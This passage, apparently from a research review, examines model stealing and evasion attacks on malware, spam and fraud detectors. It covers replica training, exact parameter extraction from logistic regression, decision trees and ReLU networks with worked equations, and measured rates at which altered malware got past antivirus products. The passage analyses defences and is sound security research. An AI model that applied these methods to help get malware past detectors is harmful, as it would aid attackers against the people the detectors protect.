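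With more than two labels, a replica reproduces a mistake only if it gives the same wrong label. The scratch-trained ResNet-34 was correct on 93.61% of inputs (A), its matching replica agreed with it on 93.50% (F), and both were correct on 92.15% (J). The replica reproduced 98% of the target's correct labels but only 21% of its mistakes. For the other two targets, matching replicas reproduced 95% and 98% of the correct labels, and 44% and 51% of the mistakes.

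The published results allow the same calculation for every pair of target and replica. The table gives counts per 10,000 test images for replicas trained on 45,000 original images.

| Target | Target's mistakes | Replica | Replica's mistakes | Mistakes in common | Share of target's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 824 | SimpleNet | 973 | 359 | 44% |
| SimpleNet | 824 | ResNet-18 | 472 | 187 | 23% |
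| SimpleNet | 824 | ResNet-34 | 371 | 160 | 19% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 639 | SimpleNet | 955 | 307 | 48% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 639 | ResNet-18 | 471 | 191 | 30% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 639 | ResNet-34 | 333 | 135 | 21% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 286 | SimpleNet | 988 | 125 | 44% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 286 | ResNet-18 | 461 | 125 | 44% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 286 | ResNet-34 | 351 | 147 | 51% |

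When the target was the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, the matching replica agreed with it most often but shared the fewest of its mistakes. SimpleNet shared more than twice as many but made nearly three times as many mistakes overall. Of SimpleNet's mistakes, 32% were also the target's, compared with 41% for the matching replica. An evader would find more candidates with SimpleNet, but a smaller share of them would work.

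The training recipe seems to matter too. Replicas that matched their target in both architecture and recipe repeated 44% and 51% of its mistakes, while the ResNet-34 replica that matched only in architecture repeated 21%. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect the shared recipe caused the difference. The evidence is suggestive at best, because SimpleNet also repeated 44% of the pretrained target's mistakes despite the different recipe. It may have done so only because it made so many mistakes overall.

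The queries may be part of the explanation. An attacker who uses the original data sends the target its own training images, and a network usually labels nearly all of those correctly, so the answers would contain few mistakes to learn from. This would also help explain why the ResNet-34 replica was more accurate than the scratch-trained model it copied (96.67% against 93.61%). When the attacker used CINIC-10 instead, the same type of replica repeated 42% of the target's mistakes, twice as many as with the original data. However, its own mistakes tripled, so it is unclear how much more it had learned about the target.

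Even an attacker who knows everything about how the owner trained a model can't reproduce all of its mistakes by training a copy. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with an attacker who knew the exact training setup. Training still involves chance, since the parameters start at random values and the examples come in a random order. The resulting models agreed on 93.4% of the test pictures. Fixing both sources of randomness raised this only to 93.7%, because small variations in the graphics processor's calculations still made the models diverge. On pictures altered to fool the original model, agreement was 67.1% with neither source fixed and 73.6% with both fixed.

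In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) examined how much an attacker's queries leave undecided. They gave each replica the same architecture as its target, then made thousands of variants by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of the replica's units. For a classifier of chest X-rays, agreement with the target stayed near 96%, and no variant differed from the replica on more than 4.35% of the images. Yet for about 30% of the images at the lowest setting, and more than 70% at the highest, at least one variant gave a different label.

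Those last figures overstate the disagreement, because an image is counted if even one variant among 5,000 disagrees. But they do show that many equally good replicas can differ on which inputs the target gets wrong, so an evader can't tell from a high agreement score which replica to rely on.

### Evidence from malware classifiers

Image classifiers are a limited guide to malware detectors. In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues judged research outside image classification too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate model-stealing attacks. Rigaki and Garcia's results on the Ember and SOREL malware classifiers are therefore useful, although they aimed to compare attacks and did not test each condition separately.

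As with the images, a copy whose design suited the data worked better than one whose design resembled the target's. When the target was SOREL's neural network, a tree ensemble agreed with it 98.67% of the time and a plain neural network 98.17%. The tree ensemble also repeated more of the target's mistakes, about 76% compared with 70%. Rigaki and Garcia note that tree ensembles tend to do well on sparse features like Ember's, in which most values are zero.

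Rigaki and Garcia also attacked the two SOREL classifiers with queries from a different dataset, Ember, less than 14% of which appears in SOREL. The highest agreement fell from about 99% to just over 96% for both targets. They concluded that attackers do worse when they lack data from the same distribution as the target's.

That conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the test changed in other ways. Rigaki and Garcia also took the test files from Ember, and the SOREL classifiers did much worse on them. The table shows percentages for the tree-ensemble replicas. The figures for repeated mistakes come from the formula for two labels.

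| Target | Attacker's and test files | Target's false positive rate | Target's accuracy | Agreement | Target's mistakes repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOREL trees | SOREL | 0.2 | 98.86 | 98.92 | 86 |
| SOREL trees | Ember | 8 | 91.16 | 96.32 | 91 |
| SOREL network | SOREL | 0.6 | 98.68 | 98.67 | 76 |
| SOREL network | Ember | 11 | 90.45 | 96.45 | 80 |

The targets made seven to eight times as many mistakes on the Ember files as on the SOREL files, and the replicas repeated slightly more of them. On Ember files, the replicas agreed with the targets five or six points more often than the true labels did, whereas on SOREL files there had been almost no difference. The replicas had learned how the targets treat Ember files, including where the targets go wrong, so the lower agreement doesn't mean that the replicas had become less useful to an evader.

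About half of those mistakes were false alarms on harmless files, which don't help anyone hide malware. Still, the result suggests that an evader may not need the defender's training data. If they can get verdicts on files similar to the ones they want to get past the detector, they can learn how it handles such files, regardless of how it handles others.

### What a defender with a public design still has to protect

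If the attacker is training a replica on the detection model's verdicts, a defender usually loses little by using a published architecture. Secrecy would be a weak obstacle because the attacker can train several designs on the same verdicts and keep the one that best predicts verdicts held out of training. However, an attacker who wants to solve for the exact parameters needs to know the architecture.

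The image experiments don't show what hiding the input features would achieve, because an image classifier takes in pixels and there was nothing to hide. Jagielski and colleagues write that their preliminary investigations suggested unknown features would not be a serious limit, but they left a proper test to later work. Rigaki and Garcia's antivirus replicas used Ember's features instead of the products' own, but most of them failed the comparison with the true labels, so they are weak evidence that features don't matter. Since a published feature list helped the attack on PDFrate so much, a defender has more reason to keep the features secret than to hide the number of layers.

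The training data is more important to guard than the architecture. An attacker without the data needs more queries, gets a less faithful replica and may misjudge how good that replica is. But keeping the data secret gives limited protection, because a replica built with CINIC-10 images still reached nearly 90% agreement with the original model, and malware authors already have a supply of the files that matter most to them.

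Many detectors also start from a public base model, which the owner trains further on private data. In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues count pretrained models as a form of attacker knowledge, alongside the target's data, outputs and architecture, and say that earlier work had overlooked them. An attacker who starts from the same base, or a similar one, already has much of what the detector learned before the owner trained it. If only a few bases are plausible, the attacker can try each one without knowing which the owner used.

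Researchers have proposed, as a defence, training detectors from scratch instead of starting from a public base model, but Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that this doesn't work. The counts of shared mistakes support their conclusion. The ResNet-34 replica shared 147 mistakes with the pretrained target and 135 with the one trained from scratch, so an evader would have had about as many to exploit either way. Training from scratch would also have more than doubled the detector's total mistakes, from 286 to 639.

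## Solving for the exact parameters of a known architecture

An attacker who recovered a detector's exact parameters would have all of its mistakes, including some that even the best trained replica misses. For some models this needs no training, because each score the detector returns gives an equation in its parameters, and an attacker with enough equations can solve for them. Writing the equations normally requires knowing the architecture, so a published design helps this attacker more than one who trains a replica.

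### Logistic regression and decision trees

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how few queries this can take. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a common type of classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and an offset, and turns the total into a probability. If x is the list of features, w the weights, b the offset and p the probability, then

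log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chooses x and receives p, so each query gives one linear equation. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

Suppose a detector with two features returns these scores:

| x₁ | x₂ | Score p | log(p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.924 | 2.5 |
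| 0 | 1 | 0.378 | −0.5 |

The first row gives b = 0.5. The second gives w₁ + b = 2.5, so w₁ = 2, and the third gives w₂ + b = −0.5, so w₂ = −1. The attacker can now compute the score of any input and knows that raising the second feature lowers the score.

Tramèr and colleagues solved for the parameters of models trained on public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every test input. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data, so training a detector on more records doesn't make it harder to copy. They also attacked models they had trained on Amazon's machine-learning service. The longest of these attacks, including working out how Amazon divided numerical features into bins, took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds and cost 15 cents.

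Amazon's documentation left out some details of the model, so Tramèr and colleagues guessed them and checked each guess by attempting an extraction. An attacker can also guess the type of model this way, reusing one set of the model's answers to test every guess. The attacker may therefore need only a short list of candidate architectures.

A neural network's equations cannot be solved directly. Tramèr and colleagues copied a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons by adjusting 2,225 unknown parameters until they fitted the network's scores. With 11,125 queries, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of the test inputs. This method is much like training a replica, except that the attacker uses the target's own architecture and its full scores.

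Decision trees need a different method, because a tree's score stays constant until the input lands in another leaf. Tramèr and colleagues used the score to identify the leaf, then varied one feature at a time to find the value at which the score changed. That value is the cut-off of one of the tree's tests. On a public spam-filtering tree with 219 leaves, the attack took 21,808 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.70% of the test set. This attack relied on the service accepting inputs with missing features. When inputs had to be complete, the attack took 42,324 queries and agreement was only 87.20%, because many leaves shared a score and the attacker could not always tell them apart.

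### Searching for the boundary with hard labels

An attacker who sees only a detector's verdicts has no equations to solve directly, but can find where the verdict changes. Lowd and Meek did this in 2005 against linear classifiers, including spam filters. As Tramèr and colleagues describe the method, the attacker takes one input from each side of the boundary and repeatedly halves the distance between them. Twenty queries locate the boundary to within about a millionth of the original distance.

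Take the same two-feature detector and suppose that it flags an input when p is above 0.5, which happens when 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 is above zero. It flags (0,0) but not (0,1), and a search between them finds the boundary at (0, 0.5). A search between (0,0) and (−1,0) finds it at (−0.25, 0). At both points w·x + b must be zero, so

0.5w₂ + b = 0

−0.25w₁ + b = 0

and therefore w₁ = 4b and w₂ = −2b. The attacker knows that b is positive, because the detector flags (0,0), but can't find its size. If b is 0.5, the weights are 2 and −1, and if b is 1, they are 4 and −2. Both versions give the same verdict on every input, so the difference doesn't matter to an evader.

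The method also accounts for the detector's threshold. If the threshold t is not 0.5, the boundary lies where w·x + b = log(t / (1 − t)), and the attacker's search finds that boundary. An attacker who solves for the parameters from scores alone still has to find the threshold.

On the logistic regression models that Tramèr and colleagues tested, boundary search took about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, about 50 times as many as solving with scores. An attacker who could accept a few errors needed fewer queries, because a replica trained on an average of 827 chosen queries matched more than 99% of the original model's verdicts.

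### Networks of ReLU neurons

The same ideas extend to rectified linear unit (ReLU) networks, a widely used kind of neural network. Each neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus an offset, and outputs z if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no neuron switches between zero and positive output, the network is a linear function of its input. Its slope changes only at critical points, where some neuron's z is exactly zero.

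Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used these changes in slope to recover the parameters. They compared the task to breaking a cipher, in which an attacker feeds chosen messages to an encryption device to find its key. Their attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker queries inputs along a random line and finds where the slope of the output changes. Each such place is a critical point of some neuron.
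2. At the critical point, the attacker measures how sharply the slope changes in each input direction. This gives the neuron's weights up to a common factor.
3. The attacker works out whether that factor is positive or negative.
4. Once all the neurons in the first layer are known, the attacker can compute what enters the second layer, and repeats the process there.

Suppose a neuron has z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 and the network multiplies its output by 3 before adding it to the score f. The attacker takes a tiny step ε from a critical point x, forwards and backwards in a direction Δ, and computes

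[f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] / ε

Every other neuron cancels out, and what remains is 3 times the size of the change that Δ causes in z. This is 6 for a step in x₁, 3 for a step in x₂, and 3 for a step in both at once. The first two results show that the weight on x₁ is twice the size of the weight on x₂. If the weights had the same sign, the third result would be 9, so they must have opposite signs. The attacker now knows that the weights are some multiple of 2 and −1, and can solve for the offset because z is zero at the critical point.

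The multiple can still be negative, in which case the neuron would switch on where it should switch off. To find the sign, the attacker can change z slightly in each direction while keeping the rest of the layer fixed. The output changes only when z rises above zero.

The attacker can't determine the size of the multiple. A neuron with z = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 whose output the network multiplies by 1.5 contributes exactly as much as the original. The attacker also can't recover the order of the neurons in a layer or detect a neuron whose output the next layer ignores. No series of queries can reveal these details, because all the versions give the same output for every input, so they also make all of the detector's mistakes.

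Carlini and colleagues extracted a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about 3 million queries, or 30 per parameter. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵ (about 0.00000003), so the two could disagree only on inputs whose scores are almost exactly at the threshold. Extracting a network with two hidden layers and about 4,000 parameters took about 370,000 queries.

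Deeper layers are harder to extract. On any one input, about half the neurons in a layer output zero, so a critical point reveals only some of the next layer's weights, and the attacker has to combine several such points. Small errors also grow from one layer to the next. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of a millionth in the first layer became a ten-thousandth in the second, which kept them from reconstructing the third until they found a way to refine each layer.

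The simple test for signs requires enough control over a layer's inputs, which an attacker often lacks when the layer has more neurons than the one before it. In those cases, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a statistical test. The test shifts the input slightly in the direction that changes one neuron's value the most, then in the opposite direction, and compares the effects on the output. It repeats this at up to a few hundred points. For a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1.2 million weights, the test found all the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

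That figure covers only the signs, because the test assumed the rest of the weights were already known. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) reports that in practice no earlier attack could reliably recover those weights beyond the third hidden layer. The equations for deeper layers often left some weights undetermined, and neurons in later layers could be mistaken for neurons in the layer under attack. After correcting both problems, Liu and colleagues extracted networks with eight hidden layers from start to finish. However, these networks had only eight neurons per layer, and the copy's output was within 0.036% of the original's on 73% of the input space.

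### ReLU networks with hard labels

With hard labels, the attacker can't see the slope change. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, presented the first attack for this case and extracted a network of 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core. But according to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, the targets had no more than four hidden neurons, and most of the parameters connected those neurons to a large number of inputs. The attack's running time also grew exponentially with the number of neurons.

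Carlini and Chávez-Saab's team developed an attack that avoids this growth by following the boundary between two verdicts. The boundary is flat except where a neuron switches on or off, and there it bends. With three features, for example, a first-layer neuron switches on along a flat plane, and the boundary bends along a line in that plane. Many planes contain any one line, so the attacker needs two different lines from the same neuron to fix the plane, which gives the neuron's weights up to a factor. To find the factor's sign, the attacker follows the boundary in both directions from a bend. Later neurons tend to switch sooner on the side where the target neuron is on, but not always, so the attacker takes a majority vote over many bends.

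Carlini and colleagues tested this on an image classifier with 832 neurons in four hidden layers and 935,370 parameters. Recovering the weights took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took another 8.5 hours. These times exclude sorting the bends by neuron, which could take weeks without further optimization. For each layer, the test also assumed that the layers before it were already known perfectly, and it calculated some slopes directly from the model, where a real attacker would have to query it. The test is good evidence that a model's verdicts contain its parameters, but it does not show that an outsider could extract them in a day.

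Some neurons may never produce a bend. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, trained 20-layer networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and found neurons that were almost always on. The chance of switching off the most persistent ones fell exponentially with depth, so an attacker would need exponentially many queries to find their weights. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had expected such neurons to do little harm to the attack, because a neuron that is always on acts linearly and the next layer can absorb its effect. Ito and colleagues show that in the hard-label attack, leaving one out causes errors in later layers. They propose recovering its effect from bends in the next layer. The resulting copy matches the original as long as the neuron stays on, which it nearly always does for random inputs but may not for inputs an evader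 chooses.

### Recovering the architecture as well

All these attacks on ReLU networks assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed that assumption for fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. Its attack still requires raw outputs, freely chosen inputs and 64-bit arithmetic.

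Their attack finds the number of neurons in a layer by guessing one, then two, and so on, and running part of the extraction for each guess. If the guess is too high, the next layer's weights for the nonexistent neurons come out as zero. A second version uses the test for signs. If the guess is too low, the attacker can't keep the rest of the layer constant, so the output changes whichever way they push a neuron. At the right number, pushing each neuron one way leaves the output unchanged.

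The table compares this second version with the 2020 attack, which requires the architecture to be known. Shen and colleagues ran both on the same server. The numbers for each network are its number of inputs, the sizes of its hidden layers, and its number of outputs, in that order.

| Network | Weights | Known architecture | Unknown architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 301,000 queries, 17 seconds | 281,000 queries, 19 seconds |
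| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 692,000 queries, 40 seconds | 562,000 queries, 59 seconds |
| 784-64-64-10 | 54,912 | Not compared | 8.4 million queries, 44 minutes |

On the two smaller networks, the attacker therefore needed only a few more seconds and no extra queries when the architecture was hidden. Where this kind of extraction works, keeping the architecture secret adds almost no protection.

Other researchers are extending these attacks to more types of network. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) covers neurons that scale negative values down instead of blocking them, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) covers convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Deep networks remain hard to extract. In *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026), Biswas, Ojha and colleagues gave their attack access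 to the target's internal values and parameters, but it still recovered none of the neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest ReLU network.

### Which detectors these attacks reach

The exposed detectors are small, accept feature values directly and always give the same answer to the same input. A fraud or spam classifier is at risk if it uses logistic regression, a single decision tree or a small fully connected ReLU network and lets outsiders submit any values they like. If a logistic regression model returns scores, limiting queries would hardly help, because a model with 100 features can be recovered with only 101 queries. A limit would help more with a neural network, since the 3 million queries of the 2020 attack would take about ten months at 10,000 a day.

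Attacks that solve for exact parameters don't work on most malware detectors, mainly because the detectors compute the features themselves. The attacks on ReLU networks require changing an input by a tiny amount in a chosen direction, and someone who can only submit files can't raise a count of byte values by a millionth. Tramèr and colleagues note that Lowd and Meek's search fails even when a service only converts categories into numbers before applying the model. These attacks depend on choosing inputs freely. Without that freedom, there is only a fixed list of inputs and answers, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1993 result that deciding whether even a three-neuron network fits such a list is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

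Feature extraction probably protects a detector even if the attacker knows the features, because they still can't turn a chosen list of feature values back into a file. Text classifiers pose a similar difficulty because the attacker can't try an input between one word and the next.

EMBER2024's classifier is also a tree ensemble, so its score has no slopes to measure. The method for single trees doesn't apply directly, because the score is the sum of 500 trees' outputs and no longer identifies one leaf. Commercial antivirus products add another problem, because the equations describe only the model. An attacker who finds where the product's verdict changes doesn't know whether the model or another component, such as a signature, changed it.

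Numerical precision also limits the attacks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that they typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and small, simple networks, and do not apply to the larger, 16-bit convolutional models it studies. Rounding the scores disrupts the original ReLU attack by hiding the small differences it measures. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) warns that rounding does not prevent extraction in general, since hard-label attacks need no scores. The same paper attacks TraintoDefend, previously the only defence that researchers believed effective against this kind of extraction. TraintoDefend trains a network's neurons to have similar weights, and the new attack accounts for this similarity when it groups its measurements.

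## Whether evasions found on a replica work on the original

An exact copy of a malware detector gives the same verdict as the original on every altered file. Few evaders can get an exact copy, so most have to look for evasions on an imperfect replica and hope that they also work on the original. In published tests, the share of malware that gets past the original this way ranges from almost none to about nine files in ten.

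The transfer rate is

Transfer rate = (altered files that evade both replica and original) / (altered files that evade the replica)

Suppose an evader alters 1,000 pieces of malware, 800 get past the replica, and 400 of those also get past the original. The transfer rate is 50%. But if the original had already missed 100 of those 400 before the evader altered them, only 300 of the evasions were due to the alterations. Excluding those 100 files gives a fairer rate of 300 out of 700, or 43%.

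Many studies instead report the share of all altered files that the original still detects. This figure can include files that never fooled the replica, so it isn't directly comparable with a transfer rate. It is most informative next to the detection rate for the same files before alteration.

### Why evasions transfer

Detectors trained on similar data tend to rely on similar features. If certain properties are common in harmless programs and rare in malware, two separately trained models will probably both learn to associate them with harmless programs. Adding those properties to malware then makes both models less likely to flag it. *Phantomware* (2026), which proposes a way of training malware detectors, notes that evasions are more likely to transfer when the two detectors use similar models and training data.

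Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, put this into a formula. Their evader changes an input by a small distance ε in the direction that most increases the replica's loss, meaning its error on that input. The original's loss then rises by about

ε × S × R

S is the size of the original's gradient, which measures how strongly its output reacts to small changes in the input. R is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. R is 1 if the gradients point the same way. If they are at right angles, R is 0 and the evader's change has no effect on the original. If R is negative, the change makes the original more confident that the input is malicious.

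For example, the two-feature detector from the previous section, with weights 2 and −1, gives the input (1, 0) a log(p / (1 − p)) of 2.5. It stops flagging that input when the value falls to zero. The table shows how far an evader has to move the input when following the weights of different models.

| Model the evader follows | Weights | R | Distance needed to evade the original |
|---|---|---|---|
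| The original | 2, −1 | 1 | 1.12 |
| A good replica | 1, −1 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| A poor replica | 1, 1 | 0.32 | 3.54 |

The good replica's weights differ from the original's but point in nearly the same direction, so the evader has to change the malware only about 5% more than if they had the original's weights. With the poor replica, the evader has to change it about three times as much, and the malware may no longer work after that much change.

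A third influence, according to Demontis and colleagues, is how much the replica's loss would vary if the evader retrained it on another sample of similar data. If the loss varies a lot, the search may find a weakness that only that replica has. The loss of simpler models varies less, so evasions found on them should transfer better.

One set of experiments used several types of model, each in a simpler and a more complex version, to tell handwritten eights from nines. The replicas and their targets were trained on different images. On average, evasions found on the simpler replicas transferred better to the targets, even when the replicas had only a fifth as much training data. A test on Android malware detectors gave broadly the same result. The replicas in these experiments were built without any verdicts from their targets.

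This advice differs from the usual recommendation for copying a model, which is to choose a replica at least as complex as the target. So the replica that agrees most often with a detector may not be the best one for finding evasions. Demontis and colleagues also found that evasions transfer better when they fool the replica by a wide margin than when they barely fool it.

### Altered malware against four antivirus products

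After training their replicas, Rigaki and Garcia used them to search for malware that would get past the original products. They started with 1,000 malicious files and two published search programs, MAB and GAMMA, which alter malware automatically while trying to keep it working. GAMMA was slower, so they ran it on batches of 200 of these files. For each product, they searched on four replicas and then scanned the altered files with the product itself, first offline and later with an internet connection.

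The table gives the percentage of files each product detected. The ranges cover the four replicas.

| Product and search program | Offline, unaltered | Offline, altered | Online, unaltered | Online, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV1, MAB | 89.0 | 79.5–82.8 | 88.9 | 80.6–82.5 |
| AV1, GAMMA | 89.0 | 55.6–57.5 | 88.9 | 58.2–59.7 |
| AV2, MAB | 100 | 98.3–100 | 100 | 99.6–100 |
| AV2, GAMMA | 100 | 96.8–98.8 | 100 | 97.8–99.0 |
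| AV3, MAB | 77.1 | 68.1–68.8 | 99.3 | 95.5–95.8 |
| AV3, GAMMA | 77.1 | 47.2–48.7 | 99.3 | 82.1–83.5 |
| AV4, MAB | 82.5 | 78.8–79.4 | 99.9 | 94.2–99.8 |
| AV4, GAMMA | 82.5 | 76.4–77.6 | 99.9 | 99.7–99.9 |

The products differed far more than the replicas did. GAMMA cut AV1's detection rate from 89% to about 56%, and AV1 did little better online. AV2 still caught about 98% of the altered files, both online and offline. MAB never lowered a product's detection rate by as much as ten percentage points.

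Offline, GAMMA reduced AV1's detections by about 37% and AV3's by about 38%. AV3's offline result looks worse than AV1's largely because AV3 had missed 22.9% of the files before they were altered. Online, AV3 caught nearly all the unaltered files and about 83% of the altered ones, so its loss fell to 17%. GAMMA reduced AV4's detections by about 7% offline and hardly at all online.

Rigaki and Garcia credit the improvement in AV3 and AV4 to cloud-based detection, but the products also updated their models and databases once connected to the internet, so the test doesn't separate the two effects. Either way, the replicas had learned from offline verdicts and couldn't imitate checks that ran only online. An evader who relied on such a replica would have overestimated how many files would get past AV3 and AV4.

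### High agreement did not guarantee transfer

The replicas of AV2 agreed with it up to 99% of the time, yet almost none of the altered files got past AV2. Among the open classifiers, replicas of SOREL's neural network agreed with it nearly 99% of the time, but MAB found few evasions on them that also worked on the network. SOREL's tree ensemble was about as easy to copy but easier to evade.

Rigaki and Garcia suggest that the network's decision boundary may be more complex and harder for a replica to learn. Another explanation, consistent with the formula from Demontis and colleagues, is that some detectors react less to the changes these programs make. If so, even a perfect replica would produce few evasions. The type of search probably matters too, because neural networks are more exposed than trees to attacks that follow gradients, and neither MAB nor GAMMA does.

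Rigaki and Garcia still found that replicas with higher agreement generally produced better evasions, mainly against the open classifiers. Against the antivirus products, the advantage was tiny. The network with extra labelled data agreed with AV1 far more often than the plain network, but AV1 detected 57.5% of the files that GAMMA altered using the plain network and 56.2% of those altered using the one with extra data. The gap was also about one percentage point for AV3 and AV4. This fits the earlier finding that the extra data mostly helped the replica recognize malware in general and gave it little information about a particular product.

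*Breaking the Black Box* found an even wider gap between agreement and evasion. Its new type of replica agreed with the 11 antivirus products about 97% of the time, but when GAMMA used only the replicas' verdicts to guide its search, 9.43% of the altered files got past the products. With a second program, MalGuise, 20.87% did. Success rates varied by product, from about 2% to 36% for GAMMA and from 5% to 55% for MalGuise.

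*Breaking the Black Box* explains that a product's verdict often depends on a few short stretches of a file. A search program can add enough harmless-looking material to mislead a replica, but the product still flags the file if those stretches remain. The study's replicas also predicted where those stretches were. A third method used these predictions, and 83.78% of its files got past the products, with a success rate of at least 75% against each.

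An evader gains much more from learning why a detector flags a file than from predicting its verdict. But training the replicas to identify those reasons took millions of queries per product. The tests also covered only static scanning, so the altered files might still have been caught by cloud checks or when they ran. In a separate check of 48 files, 44 still worked after alteration.

The evasions lasted fairly well. *Breaking the Black Box* rescanned the altered files with updated versions of seven products over seven months, and the average evasion rate fell by about seven percentage points. The largest drop was 16 points.

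### Attacking the product directly or using a public model

Rigaki and Garcia also ran the two search programs directly on the antivirus products. The resulting files evaded the products more often than those found using replicas. This is expected, since the searches used the products' real verdicts instead of a replica's, which are sometimes wrong.

Files found by searching public models evaded the antivirus products about as well as those found on the replicas, which is a more awkward result for anyone trying to prevent copying. Rigaki and Garcia ran the same searches on the Ember and SOREL classifiers, which anyone can download. With GAMMA, files found on the Ember classifier did slightly better than those found on the replicas against AV1 and AV4.

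For these products, querying the detector to train a replica barely helped the evader. An evader who starts from a public model sends the vendor no queries until the malware is finished, so query limits can't stop them from preparing it.

Rigaki and Garcia nevertheless argue that replicas are the better choice for a real attacker:

- **Speed:** A replica can check thousands of files quickly. Searching directly on the antivirus products was so slow that they stopped MAB's run on AV4 after 24 hours, and a vendor could slow an attacker further by delaying its answers.
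- **Stealth:** Most of the products quickly detected the altered malware once they were online. A search on a replica keeps failed attempts away from the vendor.
- **Freshness:** A public model stays as it was when its makers released it, while an attacker can retrain a replica as malware and detectors change.

A public model and a replica trained on the product's verdicts both let an attacker search for evasions faster and more stealthily than on the live product. The replica's only advantage is being more up to date. This matters because a model that doesn't recognize a new piece of malware can't help find an evasion, since the file passes before the attacker has changed anything. However, researchers do release newer models, such as the EMBER2024 classifier, and an attacker can also train one on recent files without querying the product.

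The comparison may also understate what replicas can do. MAB and GAMMA treat a replica as a black box, although its owner can see all of its parameters. Rigaki and Garcia expect that a search using the parameters would work better on neural network replicas.

### An exercise at Kaspersky

Researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky tried that kind of search on a neural network they built to resemble the one in the company's products. They trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious, and set the threshold so that it would flag only one harmless file in 100,000. At that setting, it caught about 60% of malware. When the researchers used full knowledge of the network, a search that followed its gradient removed about 89% of those detections.

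The researchers then acted as an attacker who couldn't see the network. Some security products compute a file's features on the customer's computer and send them to a model in the cloud, so an attacker can study the feature extractor and get verdicts without having the model. The researchers collected new files, labelled them with verdicts from the network or the full product, and trained several replicas on them. The replicas used the same features as the original, but their layers differed in number and size.

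Evasions found on the replicas worked about as well against the original as those found with full knowledge of it, and sometimes better, although the search needed more steps. Demontis and colleagues suggest that searching on a replica can work better because a search on the original may get stuck at a poor solution, while a smoother replica can lead the search past it.

MITRE includes the exercise as a case study in *ATLAS* and records that most of the altered files evaded the model. The exercise is the strongest result here for an attacker who knows the features but not the exact architecture, parameters or training data. It also supports the conclusion from PDFrate that knowing the feature list gives an evader much of what they need.

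An attack on a real product would probably do worse, because the search changed feature values, within limits meant to keep them achievable in a working file, and targeted a single model. Kaspersky says its products combine several models with detection rules, observations of how a file behaves, cloud data and human analysts. This helps explain why Rigaki and Garcia had so much less success against complete products.

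The exercise also suggests why an evader needs a model to search on. Kaspersky looked for one addition that would make any malware look harmless, but the best one removed only 17% of detections. A set of several additions removed 25% to 30%. To reach 89%, the evader had to tailor the changes to each file.

### How much a mismatch between replica and target matters

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) report the most systematic recent measurements. They tested seven types of Android malware detector with three sets of features, using apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained each replica on different apps than its target and without the target's verdicts. They used only malware that every detector caught before alteration, and calculated how each change would affect the features.

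They compared two ways of using a replica. In the first, the evader finishes altering the files on the replica and then sends them to the target, as in ordinary offline evasion. In the second, the evader uses the replica to train a program in a general strategy for changing malware. The program then alters each file against the real target, which it can query up to 20 times for a hard label.

| Difference between replica and target | Finished files that evaded the target (%) | Files evaded with the learned strategy (%) | Average queries per file with the strategy |
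|---|---|---|---|
| Training apps only | 59.4 | 96.6 | 3.6 |
| Training apps from a different year | 59.4 | 96.6 | 3.6 |
| Architecture | 44.7 | 87.4 | 5.8 |
| Features | 42.5 | 78.8 | 7.6 |
| Architecture, features and training year | 41.3 | 73.0 | 8.5 |
| All combinations tested | 43.3 | 78.8 | 7.4 |

Even in the least favourable case, about two-fifths of the finished files, on average, evaded a detector that the evader had never queried. The rate varied widely, though. One detector, trained by reinforcement learning (a form of trial and error), let through only 4.2% when the replica differed in all three respects.

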